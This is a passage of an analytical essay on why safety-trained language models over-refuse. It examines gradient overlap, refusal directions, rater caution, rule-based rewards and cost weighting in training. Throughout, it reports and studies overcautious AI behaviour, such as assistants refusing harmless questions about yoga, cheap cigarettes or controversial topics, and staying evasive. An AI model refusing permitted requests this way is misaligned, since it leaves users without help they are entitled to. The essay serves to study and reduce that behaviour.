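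If training could change only the last layer, each token's score would be the dot product of the prompt's final hidden state and that token's weights, so the gradient of the score with respect to those weights would be the hidden state. The kernel, which compares gradients, would then be the dot product of the two prompts' hidden states, and training on one prompt would affect the other to the extent that the model represents them alike.

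### Measuring the overlap

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. To track the kernel during training, they used 25 harmful and 25 pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary ones from Alpaca. They reduced each kernel matrix to a single number measuring its overall size, then divided that number by the value for a prompt paired with itself. The overlap between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts stayed high throughout and changed little.

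In one example, Lu and colleagues tracked how likely models were to refuse three prompts: a question about how to "terminate" disliked people, a question about cutting jobs at a company, and a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The probability of refusing the first two rose and fell together in all three models. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% early and midway through training. A link between a topic and harm can't explain that, since the safety data doesn't cover hurricanes.

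The kernel measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. XSTest's unsafe prompts are light edits of its safe ones, so the two sets share wording and sentence structure as well as topics. Comparing twenty-five pairs of harmless questions with equally similar wording would show how much of the overlap comes from phrasing alone. The summary number also has no sign, so it measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the other, but not whether it makes refusal more likely.

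Even in the base model, pseudo-harmful prompts overlapped with ordinary prompts more than ordinary prompts overlapped with one another, which also complicates the argument. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be a flaw left by pretraining. But if the kernel spreads refusal from 1,000 harmful prompts to pseudo-harmful ones, it should also spread helpfulness from 20,000 ordinary prompts. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of each overlap, the number of examples and the errors that remain on them, and Lu and colleagues don't calculate this. The scaling may also explain the high overlap, because dividing by a prompt's overlap with itself inflates the result for any prompt with a small gradient, making it appear similar to everything.

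### What a large overlap means for benign contrasts

A large kernel doesn't make contrasts useless. To see why, take one harmful and one harmless prompt, each with a refusal score that starts at zero. One unit of training on the harmful prompt raises its score by 1 and the harmless prompt's score by ρ, the overlap between them. One unit of training on the harmless prompt, paired with a helpful answer, lowers its own score by 1 and the harmful prompt's score by ρ. After a units of harmful training and b units of contrast training, the scores are

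harmful: a − ρb
harmless: ρa − b

With ρ at 0.9 and no contrasts, one unit of harmful training brings the harmful prompt's score to 1 and the harmless prompt's to 0.9, so the model will refuse both or neither. Solving the two equations for a score of 1 on the harmful prompt and −1 on the harmless one gives a = b = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 units of each kind of training when ρ is 0.5 and 10 units when ρ is 0.9.

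Each unit of contrast training widens the gap between the two scores by 1 − ρ and lowers their average by (1 + ρ)/2. When the overlap ρ is 0.9, the gap widens by 0.1 and the average falls by 0.95. A small amount of contrast training therefore mostly shifts the threshold, making the model more willing to answer both prompts, and only slightly improves its ability to tell them apart. This could be part of the reason contrasts often make models somewhat less safe.

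The example holds ρ fixed, but training can change a model's representations and therefore the kernel. Lu and colleagues found a stable kernel when fine-tuning without contrasts, which puts little pressure on the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. The kernel might still change if the training included contrasts.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

If overlap in the base model causes over-refusal, then reducing the overlap before safety training should prevent much of it. Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of training. The baseline used only the 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts described above. The second version added pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest to that fine-tuning data. The third kept the baseline's fine-tuning data but added a short stage before it, called contrastive refinement, which used the 250 safe XSTest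 prompts and 500 additional harmful prompts.

Contrastive refinement adjusts the hidden states at a middle layer (the 13th in the Qwen models, the 15th in Llama) without teaching the model to refuse anything. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The target is a similarity of at least 0.75 between two harmful or two harmless prompts, and at most 0.25 between a harmful and a harmless one. Pairs that already meet their target drop out of the loss, and those furthest from it count most. The stage leaves all later layers unchanged and takes less than a minute of computing time, compared with around 20 minutes for the fine-tuning. Afterwards the kernel between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts was much smaller, while the other overlaps had changed only slightly.

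| Model and training | XSTest safe prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | |
| Baseline | 73% | 72% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Contrasts in SFT | 75% | 69% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Refinement before SFT | 98% | 83% | 81% | 1.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Baseline | 66% | 34% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Contrasts in SFT | 74% | 53% | 95% | 1.7 |
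| Refinement before SFT | 93% | 71% | 94% | 2.1 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Baseline | 79% | 59% | 93% | 1.7 |
| Contrasts in SFT | 84% | 59% | 91% | 1.6 |
| Refinement before SFT | 93% | 85% | 91% | 2.4 |

The d' values are rough because they combine the OR-Bench and safety columns and treat every safe response as a refusal. They still show that refinement improved discrimination in all three models, while contrasts in SFT clearly did so only in Qwen2.5-7B. The XSTest column doesn't test generalisation, because both kinds of contrast training used its prompts. But the pattern also holds on PHTest, a set of 3,269 machine-written pseudo-harmful prompts, where the share answered was 11, 8 and 5 points higher with refinement than with contrasts in SFT. For the smallest model, refinement also stayed well ahead of contrasts in SFT when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 replaced keyword matching as the judge.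 Two of the paper's other tables give 93% instead of 83% for this model on OR-Bench, but 83% is more likely to be right because neighbouring settings scored between 76% and 85%.

#### Why contrasts in SFT did so little

These results don't show that contrasts in fine-tuning are ineffective, because so few were added. Even all 250 safe XSTest prompts would make up only about 1.2% of the fine-tuning data. Their topics also didn't match those of the harmful training prompts, which came from a different source, so many harmful topics still had no safe examples.

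The XSTest column suggests that the model hardly learned even these examples. After training on contrasts from XSTest, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused a quarter of the XSTest safe prompts, almost as many as before. A model that hasn't learned to answer the contrasts themselves can't be expected to answer more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The training method may be part of the cause. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, whereas refinement updated all the weights up to the middle layer. More training capacity might have helped the contrasts in SFT too.

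Refinement also had more harmful data. When Lu and colleagues cut the extra harmful prompts from 500 to 250, equal to the number of harmless ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 76% of the OR-Bench prompts, and the full method lost about half of its advantage over contrasts in SFT. Using five harmful prompts for every harmless one also lowered the score, to 79%, so more harmful prompts do not always help.

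The method reduces general ability. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, accuracy fell from 41% to 38% in the smallest model, from 47% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 45% to 39% in Llama-3-8B. When a judge model compared response quality, it chose the refined version over the baseline 51.8% of the time for the smallest model, but only about 46% of the time for the larger two. Pushing hidden states apart probably disturbs other information in them. Using five rounds of refinement instead of three lowered the smallest model's score on the quality comparison to 44.3%.

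Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that separating hidden states must reduce the kernel, but one step doesn't follow. They show that the product of two gradient sizes is at most a certain average, and that this average is at least as large as a weighted dot product of the two hidden states. They then conclude that the product is no larger than the dot product. Two hidden states at right angles under that weighting give a counterexample, because their dot product is zero while both gradients can be large. The measured fall in the kernel doesn't depend on the proof, so the experiment still supports the view that overlap spreads refusals.

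### Refusal in base models

If pretraining ties sensitive topics to harm, models may show signs of it before any safety training. Researchers have looked for these signs mostly by studying the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated this direction for each of 13 chat models by averaging the model's hidden states over harmful instructions and subtracting the average over harmless ones. The direction controlled refusal in all 13 models. Adding it to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

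In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. On average the models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base model or the chat model, raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88%. For two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

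This supports one part of the pretraining explanation, that safety training can build on a tendency to refuse that the base model already has. But the harmless requests in these tests were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so the tests can't distinguish refusal based on topic from refusal based on intent. JailbreakBench's benign requests would have been a better comparison because they match its harmful requests in topic. If a base model refused many of them, the topic shortcut would predate safety training. If it refused almost none, pretraining would have linked refusal to harmful intent, and the shortcut would have to come from another source.

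It is also unclear where base models learned to refuse. Text on the internet now includes refusals written by chatbots, and developers may filter their pretraining data or add text written by earlier models. Readers of the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material and that Qwen2's had used earlier Qwen models to write training text. To address the problem of chatbot text online, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release. It too refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, and it sometimes claimed not to understand. A later test found that Pythia 12B, trained on a public collection of older text, refused 13%. So some refusal seems to come from human writing. The more fluent refusals of newer base models could come from chatbot text that pairs harmful requests with refusals and contains few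 harmless counterparts. In that case, the pretraining data would have the same gap as the fine-tuning data.

#### Does the base model's direction survive tuning?

The chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction mostly doesn't work in the chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted refusal directions from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished chat model. The base direction had very little in common with the other two. By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three models.

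They then added the directions to models' hidden states while the models processed harmless prompts. The finished chat model refused all of the prompts when given its own direction, 98% when given the SFT model's, and only 8% when given the base model's. Base-model directions also transferred poorly to the tuned versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. This weakens the claim that a chat model's refusals are simply inherited from pretraining.

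The SFT version of Llama is an exception. It refused 85% of harmless prompts with the base direction and 1% without it. SFT might therefore attach refusal to something the base model already represents, and later training might replace that connection. The comparison can't establish this sequence because the SFT model came from a different developer and wasn't an earlier stage of Meta's chat model.

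It is also unclear whether the base direction represents topic, harm, refusal or a mixture. Du and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of requests for help with crime and abuse, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. The two sets differ in topic as much as in intent, and the base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts. If the direction mostly represents topic, the 85% is the best evidence in this group of studies that SFT turns a topic signal from pretraining into refusals. Extracting the direction from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic would settle what it represents.

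### Separate encodings of harmfulness and refusal

On the strongest version of the pretraining view, a model refuses harmless prompts because it can't tell them from harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence against this in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed markers that separate the request from the model's reply.

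At each point, they computed the average hidden state for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled. Harmless prompts that the model refused resembled the answered harmless prompts at the end of the request, but resembled the refused harmful prompts after the markers. Harmful prompts that the model answered showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore seems to represent many harmless prompts correctly as harmless but refuse them anyway.

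This similarity could be a by-product of something else, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after the markers. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request moved the answer toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly kept it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have moved the answer toward "Certainly".

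This finding confirms a doubt about the refusal-trigger study, which compared hidden states at the last token before the response. It may also explain why the kernel is so large. Lu and colleagues computed it at the last position of the prompt, where the hidden state mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. A model could encode the difference in harmfulness at an earlier token and still have nearly the same gradient for both prompts where the response begins. In that case, pretraining would have taught the model to distinguish the prompts, but safety training would have failed to use the distinction.

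The separation is less clear in newer models. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that labels a prompt by the average it more closely resembles at the end of the request, and tested it on prompts the models had handled wrongly.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts labelled harmless | Answered harmful prompts labelled harmful | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% | 97% |
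| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% | 69% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% | 73% |

Guessing would give a mean of 50%. These are the hardest cases, since the model got them all wrong, but a mean of about 70% still leaves plenty of room for real confusion. Lu and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test. An algorithm sorted the hidden states of XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts into two groups without labels, and the groups matched the true classes at most 76% of the time. Sorting without labels finds the largest difference in the data, which might be sentence form or topic, so this test probably understates how much the model encodes about harm.

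All of this evidence comes from tuned models. Safety training might have taught them to recognise harmfulness, in which case base models could still confuse the two kinds of prompt. However, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, refusals weakened but the encoding of harmfulness hardly changed. The encoding may therefore come mainly from pretraining, though such brief fine-tuning might leave any well-established encoding intact. Running the same analysis on base models, with prompts paired by topic, would test this directly.

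### Rival explanation or reason for the shortcut

In the refinement experiment, two versions of training used identical fine-tuning data with no benign contrasts, yet the refined models refused far fewer harmless prompts. The level of over-refusal therefore depends on how the model represents the prompts before fine-tuning, as well as on the gap in the fine-tuning data.

But refinement did use benign contrasts. It gave the model harmless and harmful prompts, labeled as such, without answers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using contrasts and does not show that a model can do without them. It is still consistent with a broader version of the missing-counterparts explanation, in which the contrasts must appear somewhere in training but not necessarily in SFT.

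The two explanations mostly answer different questions. Pretraining may explain why a model learns a topic rule, while missing contrasts explain why nothing corrects it. Without contrasts, a topic rule and an intent rule both fit the fine-tuning data, so pretraining might determine which one the model learns. A model that represents the prompts by topic will learn the topic rule first, while one that already separates them by intent may never learn it. Pretraining can encourage or discourage such shortcuts. In the film review experiments, BERT relied on shortcuts much less than a simple classifier trained on the same data.

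The two explanations make different predictions about how many contrasts a topic needs. If missing counterparts are the only cause, the same number of well-matched contrasts should work about equally well for every topic. If overlap from pretraining matters, topics that appear in text almost only in connection with harm, such as nerve agents, should need many more contrasts than topics with common innocent uses, such as killing a process. A researcher could measure each topic's overlap with harm in the base model, add equal numbers of contrasts, and check whether more refusals remain on topics with more overlap. For topics that the safety data never mentions, the same measurements could help distinguish refusals that spread through overlap from a general increase in refusals. A general increase would affect harmless questions on all of these topics, while refusals caused by overlap should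 concentrate on the topics that the base model represents as most like the harmful prompts in the safety data.

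## The case that cautious raters taught the refusals

A developer may have included plenty of harmless prompts on sensitive topics in the training data and still taught the model to refuse them, if the raters in preference training favoured refusals. A rater comparing two responses to a harmless question about drugs may choose the refusal because it feels safer, or because the instructions ask for the more harmless response. Under the missing-counterparts explanation, the data lacked such prompts. Here the data includes them, but with the refusal marked as the better response, so adding more won't help if the same raters judge them the same way.

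### From ratings to refusals

In the classic method, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and these rankings train the reward model. The reinforcement learning that follows includes a penalty for moving the chat model too far from the SFT model.

The reward model adjusts its scores r to match how often raters prefer one response to another:

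share of raters who prefer the refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_refuse − r_help))

Suppose raters prefer the refusal in 70% of borderline cases, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The refusal's score is then higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the chat model can only refuse or help, the best policy under the penalty is

odds of refusing = odds after SFT × e^(0.85/β)

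where β is the strength of the penalty. For a model that refuses 10% of borderline prompts after SFT, the results are as follows.

| Penalty strength (β) | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, a 70% preference for refusal turns into near-certain refusal, because training pushes the model toward the higher-scoring response instead of matching the raters' split. Small changes in the ratings matter most near 50%. At β = 0.1, if raters preferred the refusal 55% of the time instead of 45%, the model's refusal rate on borderline prompts would rise from 1.5% to 45%. DPO aims for the same optimum. Training usually stops well before that point, so the actual effect should be smaller.

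The example also depends on the reward model being able to tell borderline prompts from harmful ones. If it scores responses by topic alone, it will average the raters' preferences across both kinds of prompt. Suppose the data has equal numbers of each and raters prefer the refusal for 95% of the harmful prompts. With the cautious raters, the average preference for refusing on that topic is 82.5%. With careful raters who prefer the refusal for only 10% of borderline prompts, it is still 52.5%. Good ratings alone therefore can't prevent over-refusal if the reward model has learned to score by topic.

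### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had made an objectionable request. The paper attributes this behavior to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Their instructions had asked them only to choose the more harmless response, and a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues add that the problem may also have come from asking workers to pick the more harmful response at each step of a conversation.

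This account supports only part of the rater explanation. The crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs, where declining to help is usually right. For the harmlessness comparisons, they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons separately. The model could have extended its evasiveness to controversial questions because the harmlessness data had too few harmless prompts, even if no rater preferred a needless refusal.

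There is better evidence that instructions change ratings. For the tests in the 2022 paper, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The gap in harmlessness scores between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was then much smaller than in Anthropic's earlier work. Bai and colleagues credit the new instruction, but Anthropic had also switched to a different company's workers. The later guidelines for *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing over-refusal, went further by requiring annotators to say whether a blanket refusal could miss a chance to engage constructively or give useful guidance.

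Anthropic's remedy was to replace the human harmlessness ratings with those of a language model that followed written principles. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help. But the new method also added supervised training on revised responses, which rarely evaded the question. Bai and colleagues don't separate the effect of the ratings from that of these examples.

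A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that unclear instructions to labellers could produce undesired behaviour, and that after preference training a model could refuse innocuous requests or hedge too much. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it couldn't help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free stores, and warned about smoking.

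To fix this, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify responses according to a written rubric during reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded the model being trained for refusing harmful requests and for answering prompts OpenAI knew to be safe. It also added new supervised fine-tuning data, so the improvement could have come from clearer standards, more harmless prompts, or both.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

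*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, compared human ratings directly with written rules. It used about 6,700 conversations related to erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A written policy specified whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy. The harmless prompts included borderline cases, such as a request to classify hateful text.

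The human raters knew the policy and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four varied responses and rated them from 1 to 7. When the model should have refused, they gave a perfect refusal a 7, a wordy refusal a lower score, and a response with disallowed content a 1.

#### The first run refused everything

The first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the responses the raters had seen. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model learned from three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. It then scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. The imbalance had this effect on the chat model even though the safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. When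 the researchers replaced one of the imperfect responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal, the next model no longer refused every harmless prompt.

This failure came from a gap in the data, though one could easily blame the raters for it. The data included harmless prompts and good answers to them, but too few low-rated refusals of those prompts. In preference training, a benign contrast therefore needs both a helpful answer for raters to prefer and a refusal for them to reject.

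#### Rules in place of ratings

For the alternative, Mu and colleagues broke the policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it refuses, apologises or judges the user. A language model acting as grader estimated the probability φ that each statement was true. These probabilities, multiplied by weights w, were added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

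total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers set the weights using machine-written responses that could be ranked automatically according to the policy. They aimed for the better of any two responses to score at least 1 point higher than the other. They needed human labels only for the 518 responses used to refine the grader's instructions.

The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the corrected human ratings and one trained only on helpfulness data. "Safe" means a response had no disallowed content.

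| Training | Safe, human evaluation | Harmless prompts refused, human evaluation | Safe, automated | Harmless prompts refused, automated | Approximate d', automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 15.3% | 99.0% | 15.6% | 3.4 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 3.0% | 94.0% | 5.1% | 3.2 |

Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of safe responses and the share of harmless prompts not refused. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings. F1 favours models whose two rates are both high and close together. The rule-trained model did no better on d', which measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the human ratings hadn't made the model worse at recognising harm, at least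 by this rough measure, which here treats every safe response as a refusal. The rules mostly made the model less cautious, with fewer needless refusals and slightly more unsafe answers.

The refusals seem to be concentrated in realistic prompts. In the human evaluation, the model trained on human ratings refused 15.3% of 283 harmless prompts, or about 40. Up to 198 of the prompts came from XSTest, and an automated check found that the model refused only 4.5% of those, or about nine. Most of the refusals must therefore have come from the remaining prompts, which were real user messages that an automated filter had flagged as unsafe but human evaluators judged harmless. The model apparently refused more than a third of these messages.

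#### Correcting a cautious reward model

In experiments with smaller chat models, Mu and colleagues also added the rules to two reward models that already favoured over-refusal. The rules cut refusals of harmless prompts by 16 percentage points with the reward model trained on human safety ratings, and by 10 points with the one trained on outdated safety data, where they also made the chat model safer.

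The earlier example shows why this can work without new ratings. The cautious raters gave the refusal a lead of 0.85 over helping. If the rules add enough reward to put helping ahead by 1 instead, the model should refuse about 1.5% of the borderline prompts at β = 0.5, down from 38%.

Written rules score whatever the model writes, so a needless refusal lowers the reward whenever it appears, whereas a contrast in SFT shows the model only one good answer to one prompt. Developers can also update a rule without collecting new ratings. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues found that raters judging responses to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting that preference in human data would often mean collecting new ratings or relabelling old ones, but a new rule could penalise such responses straight away.

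Training with rules still requires harmless prompts. In the main experiments, the reinforcement learning data had about equal numbers of prompts that the model should answer and prompts that it should firmly refuse. The system also had to decide which rule applied to each prompt, and human labels agreed with only 85% of its decisions that the model should comply. A mistake here would reward the wrong behaviour every time the prompt came up.

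### Do AI raters lean toward refusal?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these can make a model over-refuse through poor judgement, even without a preference for caution. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest grader judged statements about responses correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. Chat models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless prompts. With a weak grader, the rewards seem to have mainly reinforced refusing.

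Strong AI raters can usually recognise an unwarranted refusal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 counted such refusals in 19.5% of one model's responses, and human annotators counted 21.5%. The human count was stricter because a response counted as a refusal unless all three annotators agreed it wasn't.

#### The relabelling test

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) relabelled the same responses in two ways. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B answered specific questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turned the answers into a verdict. In the second, the same model acted as a judge and chose a verdict directly. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determined which of two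 responses was better. From best to worst, the ranking was helpful answers, justified refusals, partial answers, unjustified refusals and harmful answers.

The two methods disagreed on 93 of 443 response pairs. Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B five times on each set of labels, then tested the models on OR-Bench's hard subset and its toxic prompts.

| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
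|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| AI judge | 45.58% | 84.76% |

With the prompts and responses held fixed, the rule-based labels reduced refusals of harmless prompts by about 5 points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5) and did not detectably change refusals of toxic prompts. By the formula in the first section, d' rises from about 1.1 to 1.3. The labels alone can therefore affect over-refusal, but this comparison doesn't show whether either set of labels raised refusals above their level before training.

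The judge's caution doesn't seem to explain the over-refusal. The judge preferred a refusal in only 11 pairs, while the rules preferred one in 84. If cautious labels caused over-refusal, the model trained on the judge's labels should have refused less, but it refused more. Perhaps the rules gave a clearer signal because they treat questions about a sensitive topic differently from requests for methods. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test this explanation.

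The judge readily accepted refusals as justified. It labelled the refusal unjustified in 125 pairs, compared with 359 for the rules. The rules classified 269 of the pairs as everyday topics on which a refusal was unjustified, so the judge must have accepted at least 144 refusals of ordinary questions. This did little harm only because the ranking put helpful answers above justified refusals. If that order had been reversed, the judge's labels would have favoured refusing in 306 of the 443 pairs, or 69%, almost the same as for the cautious raters in the earlier example. The effect of an AI rater's leaning can therefore be large or very small, depending on how the written policy uses its labels.

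These results are tentative. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory and designed it after seeing their main results. The pairs were also selected with the rule-based method, so the judge might have done better on pairs it had selected itself. And the refusal counts come from matching phrases near the start of each response.

#### When the rater refuses to rate

AI raters can also refuse to rate. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how wording affects AI judges, found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of them. In Lyu and Rahmani's check against human annotations, the model failed to classify eight of 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm, and responded to each with a refusal or a message of support.

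If a developer discards unrated items, sensitive prompts will disappear from the preference data more often than ordinary ones. A rater that declined to rate harmless questions about drugs would leave the reward model with fewer harmless examples to contrast with harmful ones on that topic. The rater's caution would then cause over-refusal by creating a gap in the data.

### Are cautious raters necessary or sufficient?

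Models can learn to over-refuse without cautious raters, as they did in SFT experiments that used scripted responses nobody had rated. OLMo-3 refused sensitive survey questions more often over its later training stages, which fits the rater explanation better because SFT alone can't account for the increase. But those stages changed the prompts and the training method as well as introducing preferences, so the preferences may not have caused the increase.

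Cautious raters alone could plausibly teach a model to refuse harmless questions, because training can strongly amplify a modest preference, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasion in response to harmful inputs, OpenAI's first rule-based rewards baseline failed because of the responses available to rate, and Lyu and Rahmani's less cautious labels produced the model that refused more.

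A decisive experiment would pair harmful prompts with matched harmless ones and give each prompt one refusal and one helpful answer. One group of raters would choose the more harmless response, as Anthropic's workers once did. A second group would judge the same responses under instructions that count a needless refusal as a mistake. The researchers would train one model on each group's labels, with identical settings, and a third on only the second group's labels for the harmful prompts.

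If leaving harmless prompts out of training is enough to cause over-refusal, the third model should refuse far more of them than the second. If cautious ratings are also enough, the first model should refuse far more than the second too, although both trained on every harmless prompt. If the first model refused even more than the third, training on badly labelled harmless prompts would be worse than leaving them out, and a developer would need to check the ratings before adding more prompts.

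## The case that training pushes too hard toward refusal

A developer can make a model more likely to refuse without changing any prompts or ratings, for example by penalizing mistakes on harmful prompts more heavily than mistakes on harmless ones. The wording of the refusals may also matter, because safety data tends to repeat a few stock phrases, and a model may learn to produce them at the first sign of danger.

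### Weights on harmful examples

In SFT, this weight is the α of the refusal-trigger study. Xue and colleagues give the loss as

α × (summed loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (summed loss on benign prompts)

At α = 0.9, each harmful example counts nine times as much as each benign one. The model refused more of the triggers when α was higher.

The effect of a given α depends on whether training sums or averages the losses in each set. With 256 harmful prompts, 22,000 Alpaca instructions and an α of 0.2, summing gives the harmful prompts about 0.3% of the total weight. Averaging, as Qi and colleagues do, gives them 20%, so each harmful prompt counts about 21 times as much as an Alpaca instruction, even though an α of 0.2 looks lenient.

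### How costs set the threshold

Weights matter most for prompts that the model can't classify with confidence. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, c_FN the cost of answering a harmful prompt (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of refusing a harmless one (a false positive). Answering has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

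p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

If answering a harmful prompt and refusing a harmless one are equally bad, the model should refuse when p, the chance that the prompt is harmful, is above 50%. If answering a harmful prompt is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The model should then refuse a prompt that has an 85% chance of being harmless. Many of its refusals will be over-refusals, even though each one is the right decision under that weighting.

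Elkan also showed how to make this change through the training data. To lower the threshold from 50% to 10%, a developer can cut the number of benign examples, or their weight, to one-ninth. Setting α to 0.9 in the summed loss has the same effect. For the classifiers he studied, Elkan recommended leaving the data alone and applying the threshold to the classifier's probability estimates. This is harder with a chat model, which outputs a refusal or an answer but not p, so developers usually build the costs into training.

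### An adjustable weight in reinforcement learning

Finding the right weight by hand is difficult, so some methods adjust it during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings, along with labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, to train a cost model C. A positive C means a response is harmful, and a negative C means it is safe.

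Ideally, the chat model would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every response. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the condition as average C ≤ d, which reverses the meaning of d.) The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

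min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−average R + λ × (average C + d)]

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weight λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Dai and colleagues designed this to avoid overemphasizing either goal, as a fixed weight might.

The penalty can still favour needless refusals. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, refusing a prompt pays off when

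λ × (C_help − C_refuse) > R_help − R_refuse

Suppose that a helpful answer to a harmless question about poisons has a cost of −1 and a refusal has a cost of −1.5. Both are safe, so the model would gain nothing by refusing under the original limit, which applied to every response. Under the limit on average cost, the refusal's lower cost can offset the cost of a harmful answer elsewhere. If the helpful answer's reward is 2 points higher, refusing becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 4. Adding more difficult harmful prompts to the training mix raises the average cost, which could push λ above 4.

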